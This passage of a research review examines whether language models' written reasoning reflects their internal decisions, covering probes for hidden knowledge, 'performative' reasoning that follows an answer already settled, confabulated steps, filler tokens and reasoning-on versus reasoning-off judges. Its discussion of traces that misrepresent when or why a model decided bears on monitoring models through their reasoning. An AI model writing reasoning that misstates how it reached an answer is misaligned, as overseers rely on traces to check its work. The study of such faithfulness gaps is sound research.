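| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pronouns (WinoBias) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

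The probe does at least as well as the most frequent answer in every row, but its lead is often only a few points. With the base version of Mistral, it did slightly worse on trivia than the greedy answer (0.62 against 0.63).

The overall figures are a better guide than the more dramatic individual cases to how much usable information the answers leave out. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked "Blaenavon". On trivia questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe's choice was right 53% of the time and the greedy answer 11%. By definition, the model usually gets these questions wrong. Where it was mostly right, the probe did worse than the most frequent answer (0.89 against 0.99).

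A probe trained on one dataset also rarely detected errors in another better than the output probabilities did, unless the two tasks needed similar skills, as two sets of factual questions do. This is evidence against a single general error signal that a model could use in all its judgments. For example, a probe that finds factual mistakes may be useless for finding a contradiction in a story.

The models in this experiment could write freely before answering, and they may well have worked through some steps on mathematics problems. Orgad and colleagues didn't compare this with having the models answer immediately, so their results don't show whether the writing narrowed the gap.

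### Hidden knowledge

A model might produce a wrong answer by bad luck in sampling, so a single answer is a poor measure of what it knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For a question q and a method S that gives each candidate answer a score, the degree of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which S ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

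A score S is external if it uses only the probabilities of tokens that the model outputs, and internal if it can also use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and added the correct one by hand if it wasn't among them. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct.

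In one example, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's answer probabilities ranked only three pairs correctly, because "Volvo Buses" came last and "Volvo" came second to "BMW". Asking the model whether each answer was true got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight.

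The probe gave the highest K for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it was 40% above the best external score, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The correct answer was extremely improbable in these cases, so the probe can't have ranked it first simply by favouring probable answers. The probe might have learned to favour them because, in its training examples, the correct answer was the model's greedy answer.

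A probe can rank answers well, however, and still misjudge whether a given answer is correct. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%, so at a threshold of 50% it would have rejected all six answers. Picking the sampled answer the probe scored highest raised average accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

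Gekhman and colleagues also found that asking a model whether an answer was true gave a better external score than the answer's probability in every setting. This limits Hu and Levy's result, because it shows that asking a model doesn't always give worse results than reading its probabilities. But the form of the question matters a great deal. When the models had to write a score, such as a number from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 10, they did so poorly that the researchers dropped the method. This may help to explain the Mary study, where ratings on a seven-point scale hardly differed between models with different perplexities.

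The comparison favours the probe in that it was trained on labelled questions of the same four kinds, whereas the external scores had no training. More importantly, the main experiments don't include an external score from a model that reasons about each candidate before saying "True" or "False". Such reasoning might bring out some of the hidden knowledge. It could plausibly help in the Volvo case, if the model wrote down that the B58 can be a bus, but the model has fewer facts to reason from if the question is simply whom somebody married.

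### When the answer settles

If a model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, the reasoning cannot make that answer more accurate. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how early two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), settle on an answer. They tested the models on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mainly tests recall of facts from 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions that usually take several steps.

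The researchers tried three methods of predicting a model's final choice from the beginning of its reasoning. The first applied a probe to the model's activations up to a given point. Linear probes on a single token failed, so the researchers used attention probes, which learn how to weight the activations at all earlier positions. The second method, forced answering, cut the reasoning off and made the model choose immediately. In the third, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text written so far and named the answer the reasoning model had committed to, or reported that it hadn't committed to one yet.

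On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the start, while the text monitor did so only later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model's answer can already be predicted from its activations but the text still reads as if the model were undecided. On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to R1's final choice before the first word of reasoning, and R1 then went through the four options three times.

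The researchers quantified the contrast by comparing how quickly each method's predictions improved during the reasoning. A value near zero means the probe (or forced answering) and the text monitor improved at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
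| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the values on GPQA are still about half of those on MMLU, so its reasoning on hard questions also shows the pattern to some degree. A probe that is nearly perfect at the start can't improve much, so the difference in slopes then depends almost entirely on how soon the text mentions an answer. The measure is therefore better evidence of when the answer can be read from the text than of how much the reasoning contributes.

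Forced answering is better evidence of what reasoning contributes, because a model made to answer after almost no reasoning is close to one with reasoning off. On MMLU the forced answer usually matched the final one, so most of the reasoning did not change the answer. On GPQA the two often differed. But these comparisons are with the model's own final answer, which may be wrong, so a changed answer is not necessarily an improvement.

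The early-exit test did measure accuracy. The researchers stopped R1's reasoning once the probe was confident enough and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, whose questions are harder, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy, so much of the later reasoning added little accuracy even there.

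A question's difficulty depends partly on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran MMLU on four smaller models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the smallest, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The same recall question can therefore require little written reasoning from a large model and much more from a small one. The two reasoning models in the Mary study had 8 billion parameters, so reasoning may not have the same effect on a model many times their size.

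Phrases such as "wait" or "actually" in a trace can suggest that the model is reconsidering. Boppana and colleagues counted three kinds of these turning points in R1's traces for MMLU. They found 0.020 per step in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 in the rest. They conclude in the abstract that these turns occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but a rate a little more than twice as high doesn't support so strong a claim. When they looked for a shift in the probe within ten steps of each turning point, the results varied with the model, the question set and the settings of the analysis. A trace that turns back is some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but the turn may not coincide with a change inside the model.

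### The 61.9% alignment figure

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied the same problem step by step in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning questions. They report that, on average, the model's internal commitment and the appearance of the answer in the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. The meaning of this figure depends on how they measured commitment.

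Normally, only the final layer's state is converted into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The method, called the logit lens, applies the same calculation to the states of earlier layers, as if the model had to answer there. At the end of each reasoning step, Li and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer's token and counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3. They counted the text as having arrived at the answer if the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it so far. A step is aligned if the model has committed and the text has arrived, or if neither has happened.

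The results were stable for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. As a check, the researchers also decoded activations with another method, Patchscopes, which matched the logit lens on about three quarters of the steps. There were almost no steps where only the logit lens found commitment, so it probably misses commitment more often than it detects it falsely.

A larger problem is that the measure tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model will give. If a model settles on a wrong answer at the first step and never mentions the right one, both measures are negative at every step and the trace counts as perfectly aligned. The text measure can also be positive when the model doesn't favour the correct answer, since a trace that discusses every option will mention it. The remaining 38.1% of steps therefore can't simply be counted as steps on which the model had decided but hadn't yet said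 so.

Alignment also varied widely around the average. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it was 0.895 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 0.193 for the version with 14 billion and 0.897 for the one with 32 billion. I find it hard to see why the timing of commitment would be so different in the middle-sized model alone. A difference in how the models write their answers, or in how the method matches those answers to a token, seems more likely to me than a difference in reasoning, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

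Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0% of about 168,000 detections, is what they call confabulated steps, in which the text continues while the probability of the correct answer barely changes. They interpret these as steps written after the model had already decided. But the definition requires only a mismatch and a stable probability, and the probability can also be stable because it stays low. They found that 85% of these steps occurred without premature convergence, the type in which the model commits to an answer at least two steps before the text gives it. They also observed that the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step, but this adds little support because the definition excludes steps with a large change in probability.

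For five of the models, written reasoning tended to raise accuracy more where alignment was lower (r = −0.42 over 35 combinations of model and question set). ProsQA, a set of planning problems, strongly influences this result, and a rank correlation was not significant. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 98.3% of the ProsQA questions correctly with an alignment of only 0.329. A trace can evidently help a model reach the right answer and still be a bad guide to when the model reached it. Whether a trace includes the true causes of an answer is a related but separate question.

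All these questions have one short answer, and none requires a model to read a passage and decide whether it contradicts itself. It's unclear which kind of question a story judgment resembles. For a strong model, the conflict between "strict vegetarian" and "cheeseburger" may be as immediate as a recalled fact, so the verdict could settle before any reasoning. In a long story, the model may have to search for two facts that are far apart. Forcing the model to answer at several points in the trace would show when the verdict settles, without access to activations.

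### Putting internal content into words

A model may be unable to describe something it has computed, even when its answer depends on it. Researchers have tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to solve tasks without writing anything first, then asking them to explain the rules and the reasons for their answers. The researchers designed some of the tasks themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation would have to contain for those tasks.

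In one task, the prompt contains a table that assigns numbers to Greek letters and another that assigns colours to numbers. Given two letters, the model has to subtract the smaller number from the larger and name the colour assigned to the difference, but the instructions never mention subtraction. Another task is an invented game on a four-by-four board, where a piece can capture only from certain squares. The other tasks are chess puzzles and sorting lists of numbers.

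Training improved the models' play at chess and the board game but not their explanations, which often stated rules that didn't exist. Both models could usually say that they were sorting numbers in increasing order, but anyone would guess that. Such guesses can be misleading. In a version of the table task with addition, the trained model often named the correct rule, but it had done so about as often before training.

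The researchers retrained both models on the board game, this time using reinforcement learning and letting them reason freely in writing before each move. Both learned to play, but again neither learned to state the rules correctly. After training, gpt-oss-20b still wrote that it didn't know the game.

These models were small and very narrowly trained, and the long training on chess damaged their ability to explain anything about the game. The experiment shows that a model can learn a skill without learning to describe it correctly, but not that larger or more broadly trained models have the same limitation. A story judgment is also easier to explain, because the model can quote the two conflicting sentences from the prompt without describing its own computations.

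### Decodable information and used information

The model never receives a probe's output, and its later layers may not use the difference that the probe relies on. For example, in the work on hidden knowledge, the models would have produced the correct answer more often if they had made full use of the information that the probe found.

Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose between answers, which shows that a researcher can use the information the probe reads, but not that the model does. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change something inside the model or in its text and see whether the answer changes.

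Li and colleagues did this with a method called direction ablation. They took the direction d in the network's activations that raises the score of the correct answer's token, scaled it to length one, and subtracted part of it from the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h − α(h·d)d

The product h·d measures how strongly the activations point in that direction. With α = 1, the operation removes this component completely. The researchers also tried strengths of 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever had the largest effect. The operation multiplies the component by (1 − α), so a strength of 3 reverses and doubles it instead of removing it, pushing the model away from the correct answer.

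The intervention changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems and up to 38% for the distilled 7B model on ProsQA. For the distilled 32B model on ProsQA, the figure was 55%, but the researchers tested only 20 cases in each 32B configuration, so the margin of error is roughly 22 points either way. The effect in that model was strongest in the late layers. This is expected, because a direction defined by its influence on the output has few layers left to pass through there. The result supports the view that the logit lens picks up something that affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer was already fixed many steps earlier.

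Changing the text tests a different claim, that the answer depends on what the model writes. Li and colleagues replaced individual reasoning steps with other text. Accuracy barely changed (a difference of −0.002) when they replaced steps they had classified only as confabulated, but it fell more when they replaced neighbouring or randomly chosen steps. This is the best evidence in the study that some of the written reasoning makes no difference to the answer.

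Li and colleagues also cut traces off and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut at a confabulated step than at a random one. They call this their cleanest causal evidence, but confabulated steps may tend to come later in the trace, after the model has written more of the useful reasoning, which could also explain the higher accuracy. Comparing cuts at the same distance from the start would control for this.

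The corresponding experiment for stories like Mary's would use the direction in the model's activations that separates contradictory from coherent versions at the target sentence. Removing this direction while the model reads, once with reasoning off and once with it on, would show whether the verdict depends on it in either condition. If the verdict changes only with reasoning on, and the model also stops mentioning the contradiction in its reasoning, the information probably reaches the verdict through the written reasoning. If the model still mentions the contradiction after the direction is removed, it has found it by going back over the text. The experiment would also need to remove a random direction with the same strength as a control, since any damage to the activations can make a model judge worse.

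## Theoretical reasons why written reasoning could help or mislead a judgment

A model can attend directly to the word "cheeseburger" when it answers, so written reasoning can improve the verdict only if it adds something that direct attention doesn't provide, such as further steps of computation or a second look at an early detail. Written reasoning can also introduce errors.

### Tokens as stored state

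Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a reasoning model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read a whiteboard with the problem on it and add one word. Intermediate results survive only if they are on the board. In symbols:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

S(0) is the user's input, M is one run of the model, and ⊕ means appending a token. The story is part of S(0), so it remains in the model's input at every step.

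The model loses less than the person does. At every step, the network either recomputes the same activations for all earlier tokens or retrieves them from a cache, so an internal signal at "cheeseburger" remains available. But the network has a fixed number of layers, so if a result first appears in a late layer, only the few layers after it can use that result at later positions. Once the model writes the result down, the new token enters at the first layer, and the whole network can work on it.

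Levy and colleagues also point out that a model can use a token to store a different result from the one a reader would take it to mean. A program that computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52 instead and subtract ten whenever it reads them back. Models learn from ordinary language, so their traces may well be less cryptic than this, but a sensible objection in a trace still doesn't prove that the objection caused the verdict.

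### Problems that need steps in sequence

Without written reasoning, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) applies the same number of layers to a text of any length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why this leads theorists to compare it to a circuit of fixed depth, which can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this limit changes when the model can write tokens before it answers.

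| Tokens written, for a text of length n | Problems that a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only highly parallel ones (a class called TC⁰) |
| Proportional to log n | At most those solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | At least all those that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |

Some of these results assume a slightly idealised form of attention and normalisation, and the claim that a linear number of steps adds power depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture.

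There is also no length beyond which further steps stop adding power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable number of steps r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

CoT(r(n)) is the set of problems that a transformer can solve in about r(n) steps, and the symbol means that the second set contains everything in the first and more. Earlier work had shown how transformers and Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can simulate each other. That alone guarantees that extra steps let a transformer solve more problems only when the number of steps is raised to its ninth power. Le and colleagues sharpened the result by padding inputs with blank symbols, which makes the same computation short relative to its input.

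This concerns stories like one in which five people each hold a box, and one box contains a ring. They swap boxes many times, and then Anna opens hers and finds the ring. Whether she could have it depends on all the swaps in order. A model that writes down who holds what after each swap needs to make only one short update at a time. In Mary's story, by contrast, the model has to match "strict vegetarian" with "cheeseburger", and a transformer can compare pairs like this in parallel.

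These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. They also concern texts of unlimited length, whereas a network with dozens of layers can follow a few swaps without writing anything.

### Filler tokens

Each added token also gives the network another position at which to compute, whatever the token is. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that replaced the written reasoning with strings of dots to see whether this extra computation alone explains the benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that the commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from such filler.

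Pfau and colleagues then trained a tiny Llama model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero (modulo 10, in every digit). The model reached 100% accuracy with dots between the list and the answer, but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked solutions that split the problem into parallel parts.

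Larger models can do this without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) added dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. On systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5, with its reasoning switched off, went from 31% to 46%. But Qwen3, with 480 billion parameters, improved only slightly on a letter puzzle and not at all on addition.

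Brauer and colleagues also showed that the answer depends on what the network computes at the dots. In simple addition problems, they replaced the activations at the dots with those from another problem. With 100 dots, the other problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Filler can't do everything that reasoning can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, so filler adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. It would not help with an unlimited series of box swaps. It might help with contradictions among three sentences, which resemble 3SUM. For example, Claudia's train leaves at noon, the journey takes three hours, and she arrives at two. Any two of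 these facts are compatible, but all three together are not.

If a model judges stories better with reasoning on, part of the improvement may therefore come from the extra token positions rather than the content of the reasoning. A third condition, with filler of the same length as the reasoning, would help separate the two effects.

### Going back to the text

The model's activations at the phrase "strict vegetarian" can't reflect a cheeseburger mentioned later in the story. If the model repeats the phrase in its reasoning, the activations at the copy can draw on the whole story and on the question.

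In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models the entire prompt twice. Without reasoning, this significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and reduced it in none. The biggest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition improved accuracy in only 5 of 28 comparisons and reduced it in one. Leviathan and colleagues attribute this smaller benefit to the reasoning itself, which often begins by repeating parts of the prompt.

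Padding the prompt with dots to the same length did not help in these tests, although DeepSeek V3 was among the models. Differences in set-up may explain why the later filler results conflict with this one. Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the dots, whereas Brauer and colleagues gave them solved examples that contained dots and chose problems that required computing an intermediate result.

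Perplexity might indicate which words are worth repeating. *PARTREP* (2026) hypothesizes that a model can recover predictable words from their surroundings, so it gains more from repeating unpredictable ones. Repeating only the least predictable tokens kept most of the benefit of repeating the whole prompt. "Cheeseburger" in the vegetarian version would be a natural candidate for repetition, but the paper's benchmarks did not involve contradictions.

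Reasoning can also let a model go back to the text in a more targeted way. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied counting in long texts and found that the model attended to the next relevant item in the prompt just before listing it in its trace. On 30 inputs with ten items each, a simple classifier identified the running count with 98% accuracy from the activations at the items listed in the trace, compared with 46% from the activations at the items in the prompt when the model answered without reasoning.

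However, a trace can make it harder for a model to recover a detail exactly. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a long list of keys and values. Either the prompt named the key to look up, or the model had to solve a mathematics problem to find it. All five models retrieved values much less accurately after reasoning, even though they still solved the problems. Even when given the correct key and the exact words leading up to the value, the models often made the value up. Four of these models were also tested in the Mary study.

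Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that related text in the trace distracts the model. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to copy passages from the prompt while reasoning, using software that permits only exact copies. Its accuracy on such tasks rose from 23.0% to 97.6% in shorter contexts, so the weakness is not inherent in reasoning. Mary's diet is also easier to recall than an arbitrary value, because a paraphrase is enough. But a model that misquotes a sentence in its trace can then find a contradiction between the misquotation and the rest of the story.

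### One trace out of many

A model with reasoning on could write many different traces about the same story, and its answer depends on which one it writes:

p(answer | text) = Σ p(reasoning | text) × p(answer | text, reasoning)

The sum runs over all possible traces. With reasoning off, the model has a separate distribution over answers, which need not match this one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the possible traces about a sound story contain no objection, and 5% of these end in the verdict "flawed". The other 30% begin with a mistaken suspicion, and 80% of these end in that verdict. The overall probability of a false positive is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.80, or 27.5%. But a user who asks once gets a single trace, after which the probability is either 5% or 80%, so reasoning could also make the model's confidence more extreme. Taking the majority verdict over many traces would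 nearly always clear this story. If most traces started from the same mistake, however, taking the majority verdict would make a false positive more likely.

An early mistake can affect the answer even after the model has corrected it. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes a case in which a model misread a problem, followed several wrong lines of reasoning, reached the right result in its reasoning trace and then gave a wrong final answer. Such cases were rare.

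Reasoning models often abandon an interpretation they accepted early in the trace. People usually take "some" to mean "some but not all", and *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tracked whether models accept this reading at different points in their reasoning. EXAONE-Deep accepted it in 61.5% of items after 128 tokens and in 17.9% at the end. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the figures were 64.1% and 11.5%. Further reasoning might correct a mistaken first judgment about a story in the same way. But the models in this study moved towards the more literal reading, which could produce false positives. For example, a model that takes "Tom never eats breakfast" literally could wrongly flag a contradiction when Tom has a croissant on his wedding day.

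The formula also shows why a bad trace need not decide the verdict, since the answer still depends on the text as well as the reasoning. In practice the text's direct influence may weaken, because the attention weights at each position have to add up to one, so attention to the trace leaves less for the text. When Brauer and colleagues added filler, DeepSeek V3's attention from the answer to the question fell from 15.8% to between 3% and 4% in the layer where it had been highest. The information now reached the answer largely through the filler. If the same happens with written reasoning, an error in the trace could affect the answer more than the formula alone suggests.

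### Comparing every pair of sentences

A story with 50 sentences contains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of sentences. Suppose that a model checks every pair, that each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly finding a contradiction, and that these errors are independent. The probability that it flags a sound story is

1 − 0.999^1225 ≈ 0.71

| Sentences | Pairs | Sound stories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4% |
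| 25 | 300 | 26% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 71% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99% |

To keep the false positive rate at 5% for 50 sentences, the model could afford only one error in about 24,000 checks.

Checking more pairs lowers the model's threshold for calling a story flawed and makes it worse at telling flawed stories from sound ones, because each pair is another chance to see a contradiction that isn't there. If the model also recognises a real contradiction 90% of the time when it checks the right pair, d' is about 4.4 for a single pair. For 50-sentence stories, it would flag 97% of those with one contradiction and 71% of those with none, so d' is only about 1.3.

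Real models are unlikely to compare every pair. At 20 tokens per comparison, that would take about 24,500 tokens, and most pairs contain unrelated statements. A model probably picks a few pairs to check, perhaps because something in them was unexpected. If it checks 20 pairs with an error rate of 1% each, it flags 18% of sound stories. The error rate may be higher, though, because these pairs already look suspicious. At 5%, the model flags 64% of sound stories.

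Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose that every error comes from misreading a sentence, and that a misread sentence seems to contradict all the others. If the model misreads one sentence in 2,000, the average error rate per pair is still 0.1%, but the model flags only about 2.5% of sound stories because the errors are concentrated in a few of them. A model can also review its objections. If this removed nine out of ten false objections in the original example, the share of sound stories flagged would fall from 71% to about 12%. The calculation illustrates how small errors can accumulate, but it is not an estimate for any actual model.

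### What training rewards

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati links reasoning models' progress in mathematics and programming to how easily answers in those fields can be checked. Developers can automatically test whether code runs or a proof is correct, and reward the model accordingly. No comparable test exists for whether a story is coherent enough, and rewarding a model for solving equations doesn't teach it how much a story may leave unexplained.

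Such training could even teach a model an unsuitable threshold for objecting. A single inconsistency invalidates a proof, so a model that checks proofs should object to every inconsistency it finds. A model that judged fiction the same way would reject stories that most readers accept.

However, checking a proof and checking a story both require going back to an earlier statement, comparing it with a later one and dropping the objection if both can be true. Practice in mathematics may improve these skills in general. Comparing judgments with reasoning on and off can test this. Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, which may teach the models something about what readers tolerate. The skill of checking may transfer to stories even if the threshold for flagging an error doesn't suit them. Reasoning would then increase sensitivity but also make the model too ready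 to flag stories.

### Predictions

If reasoning helps by adding sequential steps, it should raise sensitivity most for judgments that a model can break into parts, such as tracking the boxes through their swaps or reconstructing a timetable. It should help less with Mary's order. The advantage of real reasoning over filler should grow as the series of swaps gets longer, but filler could do nearly as well where the comparisons can run in parallel. If reasoning helps because the model rereads the story, then presenting the story twice with reasoning off should produce part of the same benefit.

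False objections should become more common as texts get longer. If a model compares every sentence with every other, the expected number of false objections grows with the square of the number of sentences. It grows more slowly if the model checks only a limited set of pairs.

Longer reasoning about the same story should also produce more false positives, unless the model uses the extra length to review its objections. Comparing traces that happen to be long or short wouldn't test this reliably, because the model may write more about stories that already look suspicious. Researchers would have to vary the length themselves, for instance by forcing an answer at several points in the same trace.

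## Judgment accuracy with reasoning switched on and off

The two Qwen models in the Mary study differed in generation and training as well as in whether they reasoned. Running the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) with reasoning on and then off removes these other differences.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the accuracy of models' judgments with reasoning switched on and off. In most of them, the model reads two answers to a question and picks the better one, which developers now often have models do when evaluating or training other models. This task differs from finding a contradiction in a story, but it is an explicit judgment about a text and usually has a known correct result.

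### What still differs between the modes

Models differ widely in how much they reason when reasoning is switched on. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral dilemmas with reasoning on and off, using each provider's settings for modest amounts of reasoning. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer, which is a sentence or two. GPT-5.5 wrote 84, Gemini 3 Flash 532, DeepSeek-V3.1 912 and Qwen3.5 2,639. Gemini 3 Flash has no setting that turns reasoning off completely, so its comparison was between minimal and low reasoning.

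A judge with reasoning switched off may also still write an explanation before its verdict. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the off-mode prompt asks the judge to compare the two answers and give a short explanation before its verdict. The on-mode prompt is the same except that it omits the word "short". *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) asks for a detailed justification before the verdict in both modes. These experiments therefore compare some written reasoning with much more of it, so the difference between the on and off scores probably understates how much accuracy a judge would lose if it had to answer with a single word. Madur's prompt comes closer to that condition because it lists the verdict before the two or three sentences of justification.

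A smaller difference is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used the temperatures that Qwen3's developer recommends, 0.7 with reasoning off and 0.6 with it on. Zhang and colleagues used 0.6 for both. A higher temperature makes a close verdict more random, but a difference of 0.1 is unlikely to explain a large gap in accuracy.

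### Prompted reasoning before hybrid models

Before hybrid models were common, researchers compared a prompt that asked for an answer with one that asked the model to think step by step first. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers that used such prompts and ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot in mathematics and formal logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

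This fits the theoretical argument that written tokens are useful for storing intermediate results. However, in most of these tasks the model answered a question rather than judged someone else's text, so it was unclear whether the pattern would also hold for judging.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks where reasoning makes performance worse. They chose six on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. The best-known example is verbal overshadowing. In experiments from 1990, people watched a film of a robbery, and those who then described the robber's face were less likely to recognise him later than those who did something else. One explanation is that words capture only some of what makes a face recognisable, and the description then interferes with the visual memory.

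Two other tasks have a similar structure. People can learn to recognize strings of letters that follow hidden rules just by seeing many examples, and they tend to do worse if they deliberately search for the rules. They also take longer to learn categories with exceptions if they have to explain each example, because explaining encourages them to look for a rule that covers every example.

Models did significantly worse with written reasoning on versions of these three tasks. The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, but it came from comparing OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning text.

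The results on the other three tasks were mixed, and one of these tasks is closely related to contradictory stories. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found in 2012 that people become worse at noticing inconsistent statements if they first try to explain how the situation could have come about. For example, someone who has just thought of a reason why a vegetarian might order a cheeseburger finds the order less contradictory. Reasoning could affect a model the same way if the model tries to reconcile two sentences. It would have the opposite effect if the model looks for conflicts, so the instruction in the prompt may matter as much as whether the model reasons at all.

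### Choosing the better of two answers

RewardBench is a set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Jayarao and colleagues used it to test three small Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model judged every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points reasoning added to each model's accuracy.

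| Type of question | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | +19.06 | +6.57 | +0.98 |
| Hard chat | +2.08 | +13.54 | +18.69 |
| Safety | +0.34 | +0.10 | +3.51 |
| Mathematics and code | +18.79 | +21.13 | +19.02 |
| Average of the four | +10.07 | +10.34 | +10.55 |

In Jayarao and colleagues' results, switching reasoning on raised accuracy more for mathematics and code than for hard chat questions in all three models. This contradicts their statement that hard chat consistently shows the largest difference. For the smallest model, accuracy on hard chat rose only two points and stayed below chance. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gains on the two kinds of question were almost equal.

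With reasoning on, the smallest model was right 46.6% of the time on hard chat and 48.1% on safety. These results suggest that a judge needs some minimum ability before reasoning can help. A model that can't tell which answer is better may just write a longer justification for a guess.

The researchers also tested the judges without reasoning but with seven solved examples in the prompt. The examples raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 4.5 points, less than half the gain from reasoning. They required about eight times the computation of the plain prompt, while reasoning required 1.8 times. Zhang and colleagues report a much larger increase for reasoning, about 6 to 19 times as many tokens, but they count tokens rather than arithmetic operations. Processing a long prompt with seven examples takes many operations even if the judge then writes very little.

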